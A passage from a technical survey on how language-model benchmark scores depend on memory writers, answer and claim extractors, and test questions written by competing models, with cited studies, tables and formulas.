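| Mem0, logic | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Sonnet's summaries kept the prices and quantities, which Llama's had often dropped. For Mem0, the number of invented figures per memory rose from 25.6 to 32.4. Kwon counts every number that doesn't appear in the first session as invented, including correct calculations that the extractor added. According to Kwon, a stronger model produces more facts when asked for facts, which makes the few figures that determine the answer harder to find. Opus 4.8, a stronger response model, didn't find them either, and scored 0.11 on arithmetic with Mem0 memories that Llama had written.

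The 24 cases are eight problems, each run three times. The summary's rise from 9 correct answers to 21 is unlikely to be chance, but Mem0's fall from 6 to 3 could easily be. In a larger run of 96 cases with Llama as the writing model, Mem0 scored 0.09. It's safer to conclude that Sonnet failed to fix Mem0's arithmetic than that Sonnet made it worse, and Sonnet may well have helped on logic.

The gap between the two systems on arithmetic still differs greatly depending on the writing model. The summary beats Mem0 by 3 cases out of 24 when Llama is the writing model, and by 18 when Sonnet is.

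### Measuring what one memory adds

A correct answer doesn't prove that the memory helped, since the response model might have known the answer or found it elsewhere in the prompt. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, test this by asking each question twice, with and without one particular memory. Their gain is

$$\Delta U(m,t) = R(t \mid F + m) - R(t \mid F),$$

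where R is 1 for a right answer to question t and 0 for a wrong one, m is the memory, and F is filler that appears both times. The memories come from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark built on the past sessions of web-browsing agents. Each memory covers one page visit, and the filler is four unrelated visits. The writing model never sees the question, so it can't simply copy the answer forward.

Yang and colleagues compared questions whose answer appears in the memory with similar questions whose answer does not. They subtracted the second group's average gain from the first group's, which removes some of the effect of merely adding text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was both the writing model and the response model.

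Raw page text produced a difference of +0.32, with a 95% interval from +0.19 to +0.45. Summaries produced +0.06 and structured records −0.05, and both intervals include zero. But the raw text averaged 9,228 tokens, compared with 323 for a summary and 238 for a structured record, so length could also explain the larger difference.

To check this, Yang and colleagues kept only the last part of the raw text, at several lengths. The table covers only the 135 pairs whose original page contains the answer, and shows their gain without subtracting the other group's.

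| Stored text | Median tokens | Still contains the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full raw text | 8,344 | 100% | +0.34 |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | +0.31 |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | +0.19 |
| Last part, cut to summary length | 282 | 29% | +0.08 |
| Summary | 282 | 18% | +0.03 |
| Structured record | 216 | 13% | −0.04 |

Among the shortened versions, memories that still contained the answer produced an average gain of 0.32, about as much as the full page, while those that had lost it produced no gain. Cutting off the start of the page did about as well as a model-written summary of the same length.

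In a second control, Yang and colleagues added more filler until every version of the prompt was as long as the one with raw text. The gain was still 0.35 for raw text, compared with 0.04 for summaries and 0.01 for structured records.

These results depend on the instructions given to the writing model. The structured records had fields for triggers, actions, outcomes and lessons, which are better suited to advice on how to do a task than to a question about a project's budget. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a writing model told to keep values and identifiers might do better. On two coding benchmarks, even the raw memories had no measurable effect, so those tests couldn't show what compression loses.

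### A second response model and a crossed design

Yang and colleagues repeated the raw-text test with Google's gemma-4-31B-it as the response model. They ran both models in the same session, because repeating 1,124 identical requests a day later had changed 82 of the scores. The difference between the two groups of questions was +0.60 with Gemma and +0.35 with gpt-oss-120b. Gemma's gain was larger partly because it scored lower without the memory. The models agreed on whether a memory helped, hurt or made no difference in 225 of 275 pairs, though in 170 of those it made no difference. The benefit of raw text is therefore not specific to gpt-oss-120b, but its size varies a lot.

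They also ran a preregistered crossed design in which both models wrote memories and each answered from the other's. It covered only summaries and structured records, since no model writes the raw text. They found no significant effect of the writing model and no same-family advantage, and the intervals excluded effects larger than 0.038.

The limit is less tight than it sounds because these memories had almost no benefit to begin with. In the earlier test, summaries still contained the answer in 18% of the pairs where the page had it, and the gain in that 18% was 0.25. If a same-model advantage doubled this gain, the average over all pairs where the page had the answer would rise by only 0.18 × 0.25, or about 0.045. If the page lacked the answer in about half of the pairs in the crossed design, as in the main comparison, the overall average would rise by about 0.02, which the test couldn't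 rule out. The null result is good evidence that changing the writing model doesn't make these two formats work, but it provides little evidence about same-model advantage in memories that do work.

*ContextFact* (2026) is a better test because its memories work. It paired each of five writing models with each of five response models on LoCoMo. Changing the writing model moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the response model moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) used a similar setup and also found that response models could use memories written by other models.

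These effects are much smaller than the one Kwon found for LangChain's summaries. One likely reason is that ContextFact's weakest writing model was considerably stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. But similar results across writing models don't mean that the models extract accurately, because models that follow the same instructions can all leave out the same playlist name. To catch such omissions, an evaluator can search the store for the reference answer, as Yang and colleagues did, or run the same questions on the original text.

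## How answer and claim extractors change a score

Extractors are also used after the response model has replied. A benchmark usually needs a single letter, number or name to compare with the reference answer, but the response model may write several paragraphs. An answer extractor turns that text into one answer in a standard form, so that "$18", "18.0" and "the total comes to 18" all become 18.

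An extractor can miss the answer in a model's reply or pick out the wrong text. The wrong text nearly always counts as a wrong answer. Some benchmarks also count a missed answer as wrong, while others leave the question out of the total, which can raise the score.

Answer extractors can be hand-written rules, usually text patterns called regular expressions, or language models. Rules tend to fail on wording that their author didn't expect. Language models handle such wording better, but they can supply an answer that the response model never gave.

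### One set of replies, three scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer each of the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set once, then scored the saved replies with three rules instead of an extractor model.

| Rule | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
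| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The replies were identical, so the whole spread of 35.8 points comes from extraction. The marker rule missed some answers that came later in the reply. The phrase rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. The last-number rule did best on these replies, but it would fail on one that ended "so they pay $18 for all 3 tickets".

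*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. On one civics subject, the same model scored 20.8% with one extraction strategy and 93.9% with another. Both strategies extracted answers with rules, but their prompts differed. The first sent the bare question and searched the reply for an option letter. The second told the model to end with its letter inside a `\boxed{}` command. Without that instruction, the model kept writing past its answer, and the rule once extracted a "W", which wasn't an option. The 73-point gap therefore combines the effects of the prompt and the extractor, and these two scores don't show how much each contributed.

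### When missing answers leave the denominator

Suppose an extractor gets a valid answer from a share v of the replies, and a share a of those answers are right. A benchmark that drops invalid answers reports a. One that counts them as wrong reports v × a. If the extractor read the valid answers correctly, the accuracy that a careful human reader would find lies somewhere in the range

$$va \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; va + (1-v).$$

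Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one extreme case, a task on the root causes of software vulnerabilities, the benchmark's own rule could extract answers from only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies. Both answers were correct, and the benchmark drops invalid answers, so Gemma 4 scored 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions, it would have scored 0.2%. Neither number is a useful estimate of the model's ability. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardized settings and an LLM extractor, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

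A second benchmark in the audit, AthenaBench, also excludes unreadable answers from its vulnerability-scoring task. Including them lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points and as much as 85.4. These are the largest possible decreases, because the new count gave every unreadable answer the maximum error.

The policy can also differ between models within one study. *Promptception* (2025), which tests how much prompts affect models that handle both images and text, counts unresolved answers as wrong but leaves out the questions that GPT-4o refused to answer for safety reasons. This is defensible because a refusal doesn't show that the model didn't know the answer, but it means GPT-4o is scored on a different set of questions from the other models.

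A token limit can leave the extractor with no answer to find. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B's replies to 256 tokens, 59.2% of them hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark's five-token limit made every GPT-5.4 request fail. The extraction rule searched the error messages instead and matched enough letters to give the model a score of 0.3%. With a 16-token limit, the model scored 81.4%.

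### Which models an extractor favors

Extraction errors lower some models' scores far more than others'. On another benchmark in the audit, the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The median difference between extraction rules was 1.3 points across the eight models affected, so an evaluator who tested the exact-match rule on a typical model would probably have seen nothing wrong.

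According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), an extraction rule can exaggerate the benefit of model size, because larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors. Google's Gemma 3 models followed the required format well on questions about a supplied text, but still lost points because their answers were too wordy to match the reference. Rules can also misread numbers, because number formats vary by language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a rule for math problems that treats every period as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German reply of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

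An early OpenTWBench prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and used that series for all its answers. The extraction rule couldn't parse these answers, and the model came last with 58.2%. Converting the symbols back to letters gave an estimated score of 83.4%. A corrected prompt then gave 83.9%, which put the model first among those tested at the time. The faulty prompt made only 17 of Qwen3.8-27B's 60,389 replies unreadable.

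A more lenient rule can create the opposite bias. Until October 14, 2026, OpenTWBench's leaderboard used the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise searched the text for a letter. Models that often left out the box were therefore scored more leniently. One model that boxed 6% of its exam answers ranked two places above one that boxed 95%. When the team switched to the strict rule for every model, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points.

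The leaderboard now shows the strict and lenient scores in separate columns. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a Taiwan-tuned model that boxed only 32.2% of its exam answers, has a strict score of 16.5% and a lenient score of 47.9%. The choice of score also affects conclusions about groups of models. By strict score, seven Taiwan-tuned models rank an average of 6.9 places higher on OpenTWBench's questions about everyday life in Taiwan than on its exam questions. By lenient score, the average difference is 15.6 places.

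A strict score can be useful because software that relies on a model's output often needs it in a fixed format. But a benchmark of security knowledge or math is meant to measure that knowledge or skill, not formatting. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks listed format compliance among the abilities it was meant to test.

### A method gain that is mostly formatting

Extraction errors can also make a new method look better than the baseline when it isn't. Suppose the response model gets 80% of the problems right with either method, but the extractor misses 10% of the right answers under the baseline and only 2% under the new method. The measured scores are then 72.0% and 78.4%, and the 6.4-point difference comes entirely from extraction errors.

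*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a real comparison. It tested methods in which a model writes lessons from its own attempts at training problems and adds those lessons to its prompt. With one such method, TF-GRPO, Gemma 4's score on competition math problems rose from 67.7% to 73.8%, while Ministral 3 gained only 0.8 points and Qwen3 lost 1.1.

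Most of the apparent difference in how well the three models learned from their mistakes in those figures came from how much room each had to improve its formatting. Gemma 4 had often failed to box its final answer as instructed, and the lessons it wrote for itself repeated that instruction. With an LLM extractor, Gemma 4's gain fell from 6.1 points to 1.5.

The same thing happened in reverse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. There, Ministral 3 gave the long answers, which an exact-match rule marked wrong even when they contained the right name. Lessons telling the model to leave out extra detail raised its score.

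### Extractors that repair an answer

Suppose a reply ends "12 × 4 = 48, and then we subtract the 5 they gave away." A faithful extractor should report that there is no final answer. A language model used as the extractor may return 43, and the benchmark then credits the response model with a subtraction that the extractor did. On a factual question, the extractor might fill in an answer it learned in training, which is another source of knowledge leakage.

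*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that small extractor models often used their own knowledge to infer the right answer. Its evaluation used a sequence of 12 regular expressions instead, but errors were still common.

Some set-ups make repair more likely. Promptception uses GPT-4o mini for replies that a rule can't parse, and instructs it to infer the most likely intended answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) gives the same model both the question and the reply, and lets its result override the rules' result. The model is told only to extract the letter, but it has the information it needs to answer the question itself. Withholding the question doesn't fully solve this, because an extractor may need the list of options to match a reply such as "Paris" to its letter.

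*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) checked several ways of reading multiple-choice answers against human labels on 1,000 replies. The methods were regular expressions, the probabilities a model assigns to each letter, and two language models trained for extraction, both from *xFinder* (2024). The regular expressions often made models look worse than they were, but the LLM extractors also made systematic errors.

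The hardest replies contradicted themselves. In some, the reasoning supported one option but the conclusion named another, and in others the model gave a letter with the text of a different option. A human can mark such a reply as invalid, but an extractor that always returns a letter has to pick one of the two answers. If it tends to pick the correct one, it raises the score.

Repair probably shrinks the differences between models and between methods, since weak models and weak baselines leave more to repair. If Zhang and colleagues' extractor finished some of the baseline's incomplete solutions, repair would account for part of the drop from 6.1 to 1.5 points. But they also found that Gemma 4 followed the format more often as its score rose, so formatting is still the better explanation.

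Clear instructions should help limit how much an extractor changes a score. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) instructs its extractor not to judge whether an answer is true, infer missing information or repair the answer. If the reply contains no discernible answer, the extractor returns an empty value. If the reply lists several answers, it takes the first valid one, but if the model corrected itself, it takes the last.

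### How claim extraction sets the denominator

A biography or a long explanation has no single answer to extract. Factuality scores instead break the text into short claims, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

A language model usually extracts the claims, so it also determines how many there are. Suppose a text has ten sentences, eight true and two false. One extractor turns each sentence into one claim, and the text scores 8/10, or 80%. Another splits the eight true sentences into 18 claims but leaves the two false sentences whole. The same text now scores 18/20, or 90%.

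In general, if a text has T true and F false statements, and the extractor splits them into an average of x and y claims respectively, the score is

$$\frac{xT}{xT + yF}.$$

Splitting everything equally finely leaves the score unchanged. It changes only when the extractor treats true and false statements differently.

When a sentence mixes truth and error, the score can also depend on how finely the extractor splits it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If an extractor produces two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic, both are false and the score is 0/2. If it separates all four attributes, two are true and the score is 2/4.

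Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice of claim extractor changes a score. They ran seven extraction set-ups on existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, and checked the extracted claims the same way each time. Six set-ups prompted the same version of GPT-3.5 with different instructions or examples, and one of these also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. In the seventh, a parser called PredPatt found the claims, and GPT-3.5 only turned them into fluent sentences. The scores are averages over the 12 models on FActScore, a widely used factuality measure.

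| Extraction set-up | Claims per biography | Claims the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen et al. (2023) | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
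| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

PredPatt accounts for most of the spread. It produced claims that no source is likely to confirm, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other six set-ups are within 2.3 points of one another, even though the number of claims more than doubles across them. So on average, finer splitting had much less effect than the ten-sentence example might suggest.

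Individual models moved more. GPT-4's biographies scored highest under all six prompts, but with PredPatt they came third, behind those by ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. InstructGPT led Alpaca 13B by 8.1 points with the WiCE prompt and by 1.2 with Wanner and colleagues' prompt. FActScore's penalty for short texts may explain much of that difference. The WiCE prompt yielded an average of 10.6 claims from Alpaca 13B's short biographies, compared with 22.0 for the other prompt. An extractor that splits text coarsely can therefore lower a model's score by making its answers look shorter.

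### Claims that the text never made

An extractor can also change a claim's meaning. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with a false statement about the birth of the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor rewrites the statement with a correct date, the claim passes the check and the false text is scored as true. Conversely, an extractor that introduces a mistake makes a true text look false.

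Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping claims that the original sentence doesn't support before checking the rest against the source. This raised the average PredPatt score from 24.1% to 27.6%, still well below the others. Filtering can't restore claims that the extractor left out.

They also rate extractors by the average number of supported claims per text. On this measure their own prompt came first with 42.3, and the WiCE prompt last with 20.0. Huang objects that an extractor could score well simply by paraphrasing the same fact many times, and proposes three measures instead. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The third, semantic entropy, puts claims with the same meaning into one group and calculates

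$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C),$$

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four different claims give log 4, about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim give 0.

The text supported 94.8% of the claims extracted by Qwen3-32B, 80.1% of those from Mistral NeMo 12B and 10.8% of those from Llama 3.2 3B. Llama also had the highest semantic entropy, so that measure alone can't show whether an extractor is good. Huang's own small extractor reached 99.0%, but Qwen3-32B generated part of the test set and the training data for both that extractor and the classifier that judged whether claims were supported. Some of the extractor's lead may therefore come from the classifier having been trained on text in Qwen's style.

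Higher extraction scores also didn't lead to better fact-checking. With the strongest checker Huang tested, balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, was 74.7% without splitting, 73.3% when GPT-4 split the claims, and 72.4% when Huang's extractor did. The test accepted a text only if every extracted claim passed, so one badly worded claim was enough to reject a true text.

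### Checking the extractor

Evaluators who save the raw replies can test another extractor without running the response model again. Only re-scoring the same replies isolates the extractor's effect, because a new prompt or a new run also changes the replies. When one method outscores another, a sensible minimum is to score both with a strict rule and with an LLM extractor. If the gain is similar under both, formatting probably doesn't explain it. If the gain shrinks as much as Gemma 4's did, readers should see both figures.

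Two extractors can share an error, so someone also has to read a sample of replies. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared both rule-based and LLM scoring with the labels of a human annotator, who labeled 100 answers from each of four datasets for each of three models, 1,200 in total. Sampling several models is important because an extractor can work well on most of them and fail on one, as with Primus-Merged.

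A language model can do some of the checking, but the result is less certain. In *LogicSkills* (2026), GPT-4o reviewed 100 extractions and flagged five. A human then checked those five and ten of the others. This turned up one clear error, where the response model changed its answer partway through and the extractor kept the old one. The human did not check the other 85, so any errors GPT-4o missed there would have gone unnoticed.

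A hundred labels are enough to identify a very inaccurate extractor but not to confirm a small improvement. If the true error rate is 5% for both methods and an evaluator labels 100 replies from each, the difference between the two measured rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. It is more efficient to run both extractors on all the replies, then label every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Verma's two best rules differed by only 33 correct answers out of 1,319, so labeling the disagreements might take an afternoon.

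## Test questions and reference answers written by a competing model

Language models now often write both a benchmark's questions and the reference answers used to score replies. The model that wrote them may also be one of the models tested. In Huang's comparison of claim extractors, for example, Qwen3-32B was evaluated on a test set that it had partly generated. Generated tests are cheap, and evaluators can replace them once models have learned the old questions. But a model may score higher on its own test than on one from another source.

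A model that writes a benchmark's questions and reference answers may have an advantage when it takes the test. It may choose topics and phrasing that it handles well. If it writes a wrong reference answer, it may also make the same mistake on the test, and the benchmark will count that mistake as correct. For example, suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the reference answers wrong. If it repeats those 12 mistakes and matches its other 88 reference answers, it scores 100%, while another model that answers every question correctly scores 88%.

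### Measuring the generator's advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this advantage self-bias. Since some tests are harder than others, they divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. For model M on a test written by generator G, the relative score is

$$r(M \mid G) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } M}{\text{average accuracy of the reference models}}.$$

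They then subtract the model's relative score on a test written by humans:

$$B(M \mid G) = r(M \mid G) - r(M \mid \text{human}).$$

Self-bias is B(M | M), the value when model M takes its own test. If the reference models average 70% on both tests, and M scores 70% on the human-written test and 77% on its own, M's self-bias is 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write tests and take all of them. They generated the tests with BenchMaker, their earlier method, and used the human-written benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro for comparison. Self-bias, a model's bias on the tests it wrote, averaged 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 7 and 4 percentage points if the reference models average 70%.

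The values for individual models are less reliable. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, for instance, had mostly negative values on both tasks, as if the generated tests were biased against it. But a statistical check suggested that it had learned parts of the human benchmarks in training, which would raise r(M | human) and lower every B for that model. Contamination doesn't affect the two averages, because the seven models were also the reference models. Their relative scores on any one test always average exactly 1, so contamination can raise some models' scores only by lowering others'.

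Yuan and colleagues also measured the three causes separately by having each model supply only the wording, only the topics or only the reference answers. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human experts when they needed new wording or answers.

| What the model supplied | Math | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
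| Topics, with o3-mini's wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three parts add up to more than the whole, so they presumably overlap, but the reference answers clearly contributed most. Wrong answers were also common; o3-mini judged only 87.7% of the generated math answers correct.

A short proof in the paper explains why this is a general problem. Let T models answer a multiple-choice question, and let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. E₁ is the models' average accuracy when each takes a test with its own reference answers, and E₂ is the average over all combinations of answer-writer and test-taker. Then

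$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

This formula doesn't include the correct answer. Self-labeling raises the average score whenever the models differ in how they answer, even if all of them are mostly right. But it doesn't raise every model's score. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time agrees with its own reference answer 52% of the time, but agrees 60% of the time with a rival that always picks A.

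### Mixing several generators

To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues had the generators pool their topic lists and paraphrase one another's questions. Each generator also reconsidered its reference answers after seeing the other models' answers. In math, these steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. (The starting value differs from 0.103 because this experiment used a larger pool of reference models.) Combining questions from several generators into one test lowered it to 0.022. Taking more questions from the generators whose tests agreed best with the combined test lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on MATH rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

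Mixing questions from several generators works mainly by diluting the advantage each model has on its own questions. A model that wrote a seventh of the questions has an advantage on only that seventh. A mixed test may still put newcomers at a small disadvantage, because they wrote none of the questions. Mixing also can't correct a wrong answer that most of the generators share, and giving more weight to generators that agree could make such errors more common.

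The advantage may also extend to other models from the same developer. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write tests and ten models take them. They define a test-taker's family advantage as its average score on tests by its own developer's models minus its average score on tests by other developers' models. This formula doesn't correct for difficulty. If OpenAI's models happen to write easy tests, every OpenAI model will appear to have a family advantage, even if its competitors also score higher on those tests. Comparing test-takers on the same tests, as the relative score does, fixes this. Zheng and colleagues report that self and family effects vary from one set of tests to another.

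### Writing the test and grading it

For open-ended tasks, the model that writes the test often grades it too. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these roles for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models translated texts into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages they are less proficient in.

To test writing alone, each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three models translated them, and a separate translation metric scored the results. To test grading alone, the models scored translations of human-written texts. In the combined condition, one model wrote the texts and scored the translations. The measure is

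$$\text{bias}_i = \text{rank of } i \text{ on its own benchmark} - \text{average rank of } i \text{ on the others' benchmarks}.$$

Rank 1 is the best of three, so a negative number means that a model ranks higher on its own benchmark than on the others'. In the combined condition, Claude had an average rank of 1.12 on its own benchmark, compared with 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. The mean of the last two is 1.67, so Claude's bias is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55.

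| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades human-written tests | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and grades the test | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the three models both wrote and graded the test, each came first on its own benchmark. All three showed significantly more bias when they did both than when they only wrote, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The evidence is mixed, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. Only Claude's results suggest that writing the test added to the bias from grading, though the comparison is loose because the two conditions used different texts.

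The writing bias seems to come partly from repetitive text. When writing in Aymara and Bemba, Gemini got stuck repeating a phrase in 22.3% of its texts, GPT-4.1 in 5.8% and Claude in none. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about cell phones ended with dozens of repetitions of the word "lurawinak", and Gemini translated the repetitions as "carrying out various other activities". Other models were somewhat more likely to copy such repetition into their translations, which lowered their scores. For all three generators, the writing bias was smaller on the 50 most varied texts than on the 50 most repetitive ones. Gemini's was −0.17 on the varied texts and −0.24 on the repetitive ones.

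The writing bias was close to zero when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. When they wrote chatbot questions in English and also graded the replies, the bias was −0.02 for Gemini and 0.01 for Claude. GPT-4.1's was −0.21, but its benchmark also gave both rivals better ranks than the other benchmarks did. It probably produced more tied scores, which improve every model's rank, so only part of the −0.21 is likely to be favoritism. The large effects in the table may therefore not apply to tests written in English.

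### When annotators correct a model's answers

Having people check a model's reference answers doesn't necessarily remove that model's advantage. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can describe a dataset after reading the paper that introduced it. The descriptions follow Croissant, a standard format with 30 fields, such as the dataset's license, how its creators collected the data, and its known biases.

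Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the seed model, meaning that it drafted the reference answers by filling in all 30 fields for each of 102 papers. At least three annotators then checked each entry against the paper. They replaced 376 of the 3,060 entries, so about 88% of the reference answers are still Sonnet 4.5's.

This saves a lot of work, but the annotators are judging whether an entry is acceptable instead of writing their own. Some fields have several defensible answers. The annotators disagreed, for example, over whether a dataset's publisher is the site that hosts it, the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' institution. If they accept the seed model's choice, a competing model that chose differently can lose points even though the reference answer isn't clearly wrong.

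To measure this effect, Arda and colleagues repeated the process on ten papers with GPT-5.4 as the seed model. They then scored the same outputs from 0 to 1 against both sets of reference answers. The table shows some results for systems that fill in all fields in a single pass.

| Model | Sonnet 4.5 as seed | GPT-5.4 as seed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 | +0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 | −0.190 |
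| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 | +0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 | −0.063 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 | −0.014 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.546 | 0.559 | +0.013 |

Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.151 when Sonnet 4.5 writes the reference answers and trails by 0.296 when GPT-5.4 writes them. Ten papers is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's higher score runs from 0.886 to 0.965, far above its lower score of 0.673.

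Arda and colleagues list the seed model, Sonnet 4.5, separately from their ranking because they attribute most of its score to agreement with its own output. It scored 0.861 on the main test set of 88 papers, while the highest-ranked system, the newer Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709. Leaving the seed model out avoids the worst distortion without changing any other model's score, but related models keep a smaller advantage. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.100 when Sonnet 4.5 is the seed, but trails it by 0.033 when GPT-5.4 is the seed.

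GPT-5.4's rise seems to come mostly from matching its own earlier output, and much less from a general advantage for anything GPT-5.4 writes. Arda and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in four agentic systems, which split the task into several steps. When GPT-5.4 became the seed, their scores changed by between −0.059 and +0.073, while the score of the single-pass version, which works the same way as the seeding step, rose by 0.257.

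A seed model can therefore distort a comparison between methods even when the response model stays the same. One of the agentic systems, Parallel Specialists, divides the fields among five model calls. With GPT-5.4 as the response model, the single-pass method leads it by 0.094 when Sonnet 4.5 is the seed and by 0.278 when GPT-5.4 is. With Sonnet 4.6, which seeded neither set, the lead is 0.062 under the Sonnet 4.5 seed and 0.061 under the GPT-5.4 seed. The single-pass method beat the agentic systems with every response model under both seeds, so that finding doesn't depend on which of the two seeds was used. But to measure the size of the gain, an evaluator should use a response model that didn't write the reference answers.

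Phrasing doesn't appear to explain much of the seed model's effect. When Arda and colleagues had two other models paraphrase the free-text reference answers for 30 papers, the ranking of systems hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Yuan and colleagues also found that wording had a small effect.

### Less favoritism in search tests

Evidence from search is more reassuring. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and the smaller model T5 write queries from randomly chosen passages. Professional assessors kept 31 of the 97 queries. The researchers then compared 31 search systems on these queries and on 51 real ones, using human judgments of which documents were relevant.

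The systems ranked similarly on the real and generated queries (Kendall's τ = 0.815). All types of systems scored higher on the generated queries, but GPT-based systems didn't benefit noticeably more from GPT-4's queries, nor T5-based systems from T5's. When GPT-4 also made the relevance judgments for the generated queries, τ was 0.857. But τ fell to 0.157 when the researchers treated the passage used to generate each query as its only correct result, so even queries that work well can give poor rankings if the reference answers are generated crudely.

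These results don't contradict the evidence of self-bias. In the comparison with human judgments, the models supplied only the questions, so the main cause that Yuan and colleagues identified, a model's own wrong answers, was absent. People also removed two-thirds of the questions. The researchers looked for favoritism by inspecting plots of the scores, and with only 18 queries from GPT-4, they could easily have missed a small effect.

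A later analysis of data from the same search evaluation, by Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, used a linear mixed-effects model to look for smaller effects. This is a regression that estimates several influences on a score at once and allows for some systems being better than others overall. In simplified form,

$$\text{score} = \text{baseline} + a\,J + b\,S + c\,JS + \text{other terms},$$

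where J is 1 if GPT-4 made the relevance judgments and 0 if people did, and S is 1 for a GPT-based system and 0 for a traditional one. Here a is the extra score from having GPT-4 as the judge, and it cancels when one compares two systems. The coefficient c is the additional gain for GPT-based systems, which doesn't cancel.

The results depended on how the analysis scored the searches. With mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top, a was 0.069 and c was 0.032, which was statistically significant. With NDCG, the measure used in the HyDE tests but reported here on a scale from 0 to 1, a was 0.207 and c was 0.018, which could easily be chance. Systems that combined GPT and T5 lost 0.027 in mean average precision under GPT-4's judgments, which is hard to explain if GPT-4 simply favors systems that use related models.

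Both studies therefore support using generated search tests to compare systems more than to estimate how good a system is. The later study also gives some evidence of favoritism toward GPT-based systems, but the effect is small and inconsistent across measures.

### What a high correlation can hide

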